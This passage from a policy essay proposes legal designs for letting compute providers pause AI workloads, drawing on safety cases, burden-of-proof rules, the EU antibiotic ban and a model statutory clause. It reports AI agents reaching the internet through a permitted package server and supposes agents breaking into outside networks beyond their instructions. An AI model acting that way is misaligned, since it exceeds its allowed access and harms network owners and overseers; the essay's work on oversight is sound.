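- A control case argues that the safeguards around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.
- An alignment case argues that the model would not try.

Critics of burden-shifting reply that safety may be as hard to prove as danger, and the current state of AI safety cases supports this view. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has made an alignment case showing that a model is harmless wherever it is deployed. The paper also argues that a Google DeepMind safety case presented as an inability case was really a control case, because it assumed human oversight of the model. Companies that build on someone else's model therefore have to design their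 own controls and show that they work, which proved difficult in the paper's trial.

If a provider suspends a job for breaking into outside networks, the customer should only have to show that the job can no longer do that, not that its model is safe in general. The customer could replace every credential the agents had used and give the provider a short list of addresses that the job needs to reach. The provider could block connections to all other addresses on its own network equipment, outside the agents' control, and test the block before restarting the job. This is a control case for one workload and one type of harm, and the two companies could probably complete it in a day or two.

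Even a short list of permitted servers can leave a route to the internet. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal server they were allowed to use for software packages. The customer would therefore have to show what each permitted server could connect to. For jobs that need the open internet, the customer would have to offer another safeguard, such as human approval of every login to an outside system.

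The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion when someone challenges an immediately effective order. The challenger must first produce evidence against the order, but NRC staff must then persuade the presiding officer that it is justified. The NRC amended its rule in 2015 to make this clear, after a judge in an earlier case worried that the text could be read to put both burdens on the person under the order.

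The same division would suit AI workloads. The customer should have to produce credible evidence that it has dealt with the problem, and the provider should then have to persuade a reviewer that the evidence is inadequate. If the customer also had to persuade the reviewer, a provider with a grudge could keep the job offline by doing nothing. The provider should also have to give the customer access to the job's saved state and the relevant traffic records, because the provider would otherwise hold most of the evidence the customer needs.

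### Acting while the science is unsettled

The first three designs work best when a job has done something. If a model has only shown a dangerous ability in tests, there may be no incident to confirm and nothing obvious for the customer to fix. European law applies the precautionary principle to harms that scientists consider possible but can't yet confirm.

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics used in animal feed to make livestock grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, so that related drugs might stop working for them. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how weak the evidence looked against one of the four, virginiamycin. Denmark had already banned it based on a laboratory report, although the report stated that there was no acute threat because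 Danish doctors were not yet using that class of drug. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk in Denmark and thought a full assessment would need better data. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld it in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002). The court held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, and did not have to wait when it was "impossible to carry out a full risk assessment in the time available". But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on scientifically unverified conjecture. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals,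 CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), there must be some probability of harm, and the authorities can't demand zero risk.

The Council could reject its own committee's advice, but it had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. This gives companies some protection against a politician's hunch, but the court would overturn a decision only for a manifest error and refused to choose between competing scientific views.

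Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law, also from 2002, sets a similar test. Under the version kept in British law, *Precautionary principle*, authorities may adopt provisional measures while they wait for better information if they have assessed the available information and identified a possibility of harm to health, but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

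"Possibility" is a very low threshold, and critics can fairly say that almost any capable AI model might do harm. The limit on hypothetical risks excludes some of these claims. If a model has blacked out a simulated power grid in repeated tests, the results are evidence about that model, as the studies of resistant bacteria were evidence about virginiamycin. An official's belief that another model might be able to do the same is conjecture until someone tests it. But the tests on the first model don't show that anyone will use it against a real grid, so a regulator should start with a mild measure, such as blocking publication of the weights.

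The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) noted in 2015 that most experts don't think the precautionary principle calls for bans or for reversing the burden of proof. A regulator could therefore act provisionally under the principle and still have to justify its action.

Provisional measures can last a long time, though. The antibiotics regulation described its ban as an interim measure. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) records that in June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health. The ban was still in force when Pfizer lost in September 2002, and the EU extended it to all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. That may have been good policy, because resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it spreads. But a company facing a provisional AI suspension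 would have good reason to want a fixed end date rather than a promise of review within a reasonable time.

The antibiotic cases also took months of scientific argument before the ban, so they are a poor guide to what a provider should do overnight, but more useful for what a regulator might do in the following weeks. The court let the Council ban another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, without a separate opinion from the committee, because good evidence already existed about related drugs. By the same reasoning, if one customer's agents attacked outside networks without being told to, a regulator might restrict other jobs running the same model before any of them had attacked anyone. The regulator would need some evidence that the model was the cause, rather than the first customer's instructions or tools.

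### The four designs in the worked case

| Design | Hour 0 | Hour 6 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising threshold | Supports a short pause if the traffic looks like attempted break-ins | The confirmed intrusion supports a longer halt | The provider must still have grounds to continue |
| Listed events | Not met by connections alone, but repeated password attempts could be on the list | Met, if the victim's statement matches the traffic | Still met, but the event is now three days old |
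| Burden on the customer | Has not shifted | Shifts to the customer | The forensic report helps the customer find out what to fix |
| Precaution | Nobody has evidence about the model itself | Little has changed | A regulator has reason to examine other jobs running the same model |

None of the designs justifies stopping the whole job at hour 0 if the provider has seen only ordinary connections to dozens of organisations. The provider could block those connections and ask the customer to explain them. If it has also seen repeated password attempts, the rising threshold allows a six-hour pause, which the provider should use to call the organisations involved.

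The victim's confirmation at hour 6 then arrives just in time for the provider to continue the halt. The customer has to respond with more than a statement that its logs are clean.

The forensic report on day 3 mostly affects what the customer has to fix. Telling the agents to behave better would be weak evidence of safety, because they had already gone beyond their instructions. A list of permitted addresses that the provider enforces would be much stronger evidence, and with it the job might be running again by day 5.

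The customer wouldn't need to wait for the three-week evaluation, because the network limits would work regardless of its findings. The limits could be lifted gradually if the results were reassuring. If the evaluators found a seriously dangerous ability unrelated to the intrusion, such as the ability to black out a power grid, a regulator would take over the question and could act provisionally on that evidence.

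Each design also compensates for failures in the others. If the list omits a new kind of attack, the provider can still act on suspicion. If the suspicion is wrong, the pause expires. And if the provider can't discover what happened inside the job, the burden moves to the customer, who is better placed to find out. The combination works worst when the customer can't investigate either, for example when it is a small firm running a downloaded model it doesn't understand. Such a firm may have to accept strict network limits or hire someone who can help.

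### A model clause

The following wording is an illustration of how a legislature might combine the first three designs.

> A compute provider may pause a workload for up to six hours, without liability to the customer, if it has recorded reasonable grounds to suspect that the workload is entering or trying to enter a computer system without the owner's permission. It may continue the suspension only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this has happened. The system owner's signed statement is sufficient if it matches the provider's traffic records. Without such grounds, the provider may only block connections to the systems concerned, for up to two more days. Once the customer produces credible evidence that the workload can no longer enter outside systems without permission, the provider must let the workload resume within two days unless the provider persuades an independent reviewer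 that the evidence is inadequate.

The words "it suspects, on reasonable grounds" adopt the two-part test from O'Hara, which rules out pauses ordered on a pretext and pauses ordered by software alone. The provider would therefore need someone on duty to confirm each pause. Confirmation may take several minutes, and a legislature that considered this delay too dangerous could allow an automatic pause of perhaps half an hour while a person reviewed the evidence.

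The six hours and two days are guesses, and lawmakers should adjust them once providers have measured how quickly victims respond and how often alarms are false. The reviewer also has to be in place before the first emergency, because the provider must let the job resume if nobody is available to decide within two days.

The clause covers attempted and successful break-ins, but not a capable model that hasn't attacked anyone. A provider shouldn't have to judge from network traffic whether such a model is dangerous. A separate power could let a public authority order the least restrictive provisional step when tests of a particular model show a severe danger. The order would need an end date, and the authority would have to publish as much of its evidence as it safely can.
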